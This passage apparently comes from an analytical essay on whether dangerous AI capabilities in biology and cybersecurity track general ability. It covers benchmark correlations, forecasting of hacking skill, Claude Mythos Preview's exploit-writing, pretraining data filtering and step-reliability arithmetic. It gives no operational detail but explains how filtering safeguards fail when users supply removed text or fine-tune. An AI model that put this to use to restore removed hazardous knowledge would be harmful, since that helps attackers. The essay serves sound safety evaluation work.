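The general score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation across the 12 ordinary benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The hazardous-knowledge test therefore behaved like another test of general ability. This supports using compute as an early warning, at least for models that differ as much as these, which ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

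But even with a correlation of 0.86, hazardous-knowledge scores would vary about half as much among models with the same general score as they do among all models, since √(1 − 0.86²) is 0.51. These differences can matter most among the leading models, which have similar general scores. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that four leading models of the time scored from 45 to 75 per cent on the chemistry questions.

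Some of the correlation may also come from skill at taking tests. A model that is better at spotting clues in the answer choices would score higher on both general and hazardous tests without knowing more biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer would get 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The paper's stricter version of the test drops every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868 of the 1,273 questions.

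Knowing about attacks is also different from carrying them out. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that, in Amazon's tests, the model showed more knowledge of cybersecurity than its predecessor but was no better at practical hacking challenges.

Beam's results in biology are uneven too.

| Test | Beam's rank among 13 open models |
| --- | --- |
| General molecular biology | 8th |
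| Advanced biology problems | 8th |
| Virology laboratory knowledge | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory knowledge of human pathogens | 1st |
| Two multi-step biology tasks on a computer | 11th in both |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would probably not expect the fourth. But the ranking exaggerates the difference. The top five models on the pathogen test were within one point, and the test has only 100 questions, so a different set of questions could easily have moved Beam's score by 5 points. The better lesson is that all 13 models, including the weakest, beat the reference score for human experts on the pathogen test. A developer who tested only the models with the best general scores would have missed several that scored above the experts.

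Reflection also measured whether such knowledge helps a beginner. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, but it suggests that a model can beat experts on a written test and still be of little use to most beginners.

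### Forecasting a dangerous skill

If dangerous skills follow general ones, forecasters should be able to predict them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a method that fits an S-shaped curve, of the kind used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the relationship between the best models' test scores and a measure such as their general capability. Suppose the best scores on a hacking test were 12 per cent at a general level of 120 and 27 per cent at 130. The curve would then predict 50 per cent at 140 and 73 per cent at 150. The researchers compared several methods on older benchmarks and applied the best one to three tests of AI agents, including Cybench, a set of puzzles from cybersecurity competitions.

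A forecast like this can stop working when the test becomes too easy. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). So Cybench can't show how much better the next model is.

AI systems' cyber skills have risen quickly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites a British government finding that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10 to 50 per cent in two years. It also cites an estimate by the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months, or increases about elevenfold in two years. The two increases fit the idea that hacking follows general software skill, but they are weak evidence for it because almost every AI score rose over those two years.

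Long attacks are especially hard to forecast because a small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole attack 12 per cent of the time. That rises to 36 per cent if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and to 67 per cent at 98 per cent.

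British and American government testers saw a similar pattern in July 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In a simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60 per cent as far as the leading American models, which averaged 28.5. But it completed the attack only once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. Counting completed attacks makes Kimi K3 look much further behind than counting steps does, so steps are the better measure for an early warning.

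The quantity that matters most is uplift, or how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it, and benchmark scores don't measure it directly. Measuring uplift takes trials with human participants, which can last for months, while developers release new models every few weeks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials to train a program that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. The program would use different predictors for each danger, such as biology exams for biological risk and programming tests for cyber risk, rather than a single score for all of them.

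### Where Mythos's hacking skill came from

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access because of the model's skill at hacking. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a step change in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when instructed to. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginner-level hacking tasks.

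Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained the model for these skills. Its post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), as quoted in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), calls them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, this is a clear case of a dangerous skill appearing without anyone aiming for it. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) accepts Anthropic's account and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported similar results with his company's coding model.

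*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions this and suggests that Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits that method well because a program can check whether an attack worked. On this account, most of the improvement came from that training rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger initial training run.

Two findings favour Anthropic's account. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that the model's score on a general capability index also jumped, which specialised training in hacking alone wouldn't explain. And Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This could be because hacking ability comes with general ability, though both companies could also have trained their models for it.

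The two accounts are closer than they seem, because most of hacking is reading, writing and testing code, and Anthropic openly worked on its models' coding. If a model gets better at hacking because it got better at coding, that shows that closely related skills improve together, but it isn't evidence that coding also improves skill in biology. Anthropic could settle the matter by testing copies of the model from before and after each stage of training, or by training a model without any security tasks.

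The answer affects how much testers can infer from a developer's training plans. If Anthropic is right that it didn't train the model on cyberattacks, a developer can't rule out a dangerous skill on the grounds that it never trained for it. If Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, a developer's choice of training tasks can raise a dangerous skill well above the level that the model's general score would predict.

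### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If dangerous knowledge were inseparable from general ability, removing it would make a model worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with and without documents about dangerous biology.

Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of warning words. More than 90 per cent of documents passed without being flagged. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In the other version, a small program checked the flagged documents for the final part of training and let harmless ones back in. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation, and the researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens.

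The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the hazardous-biology test, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology. The effect of filtering also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge after training quickly stopped working, even when the new text was ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

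So a model can lack one kind of dangerous knowledge and otherwise be normal. But these models were small by current standards, and the test measured knowledge of facts, which is easier to leave out than skills.

Anthropic got a smaller effect by filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 33 per cent relative reduction in harmful capability, with useful abilities intact. According to a summary of the paper, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. If each question had four choices, random guessing would score 25 per cent, and the filter would have removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The unfiltered model scored poorly to begin with, so it is hard to predict how well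 the filter would work on a strong one.

More precise filters remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this can shape a model's abilities cheaply and at scale, even when some of the labels are wrong. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has already filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model.

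The main weakness of filtering is that users can supply the information it removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text. In a later post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when it may work only for a time.

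The same weakness could be useful to a company that controls access to its model. The company could train the model without the dangerous material and let only trusted researchers connect it to a database containing that material.

Filtering is also harder when a dangerous skill uses the same knowledge as a valuable one. A model that can find flaws to fix can also exploit them, so removing the skill would take it away from defenders too. Anthropic has developed an experimental method called GRAM for separating dual-use abilities (ones with both good and harmful uses), but warns that some may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Anthropic has measured GRAM only by how well models predict text, and hasn't tried it on its largest models.

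### A flat score and then a jump

A dangerous skill can remain low for years while a model improves, if one essential component is missing. Suppose a harmful task has three parts: knowing the subject, planning the work, and operating specialised software. A model must get all three right to succeed, and its chances of success on each part are independent. Its general score is the average of its scores on knowledge and planning tests, which are assumed to be equal for simplicity. It operates the software successfully only 2 per cent of the time without a suitable interface, and 90 per cent of the time with one.

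| Version | General score | Success without the interface | Success with the interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.7% | 32% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.3% | 58% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.6% | 73% |

A developer who tests each version without the interface sees the general score more than double while the success rate on the dangerous skill stays below 2 per cent, so the two seem unrelated. Then someone outside the company writes the interface, and version 4's success rate immediately rises from 1.6 to 73 per cent, with no change in its general score or training compute.

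The developer could have avoided the surprise by writing a rough interface and testing every version with it. As the last column shows, the results would have been 14, 32, 58 and 73 per cent, a steady rise that closely follows the general score. The general score was a good warning, but only of what the model could do once it had the missing part. A test without that part mainly measures the effect of lacking it and gives little information about the rest of the skill.

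The missing part could be scaffolding, a second model, or a document, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. It could also come with a new version of the same model. No model had completely broken into AISI's simulated network Cooling Tower until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, about a month after the original announcement, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports.

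Testing a model only a few times can make such a jump look sharper than it is. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. A score of zero out of ten is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, and an attacker can usually try more than ten times.

### Specialised biology models

Some AI systems learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, for example, is trained on protein data. Such a model could help design a medicine and might also help design something harmful. It would do very badly on tests of mathematics or general knowledge, if it could take them at all, so its general score would not reveal this risk.

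Compute thresholds can miss these models too. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of biological sequences takes about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1 per cent of the European threshold.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't be enough, because both laws also require generality. California's covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A biology-only model seems to fall outside that definition at any size. The European definition, which accompanies a copy of *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, so a narrow biology model may fall outside it as well. These definitions make sense if danger comes with general ability, but any danger from a specialist model would come from one ability.

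Specialised models are of limited use to novices, who usually don't know what to ask for, how to judge the output or what to do with it. A general model can supply some of this knowledge. SecureBio has found that a general model from OpenAI excels at running protein-design workflows, so each kind of model may supply what the other lacks. Testing them separately could therefore give reassuring results while missing what they can do together. It would be better to test the general model with the best publicly available specialised tools, and to test it again when a better tool comes out, even if the general model hasn't changed.
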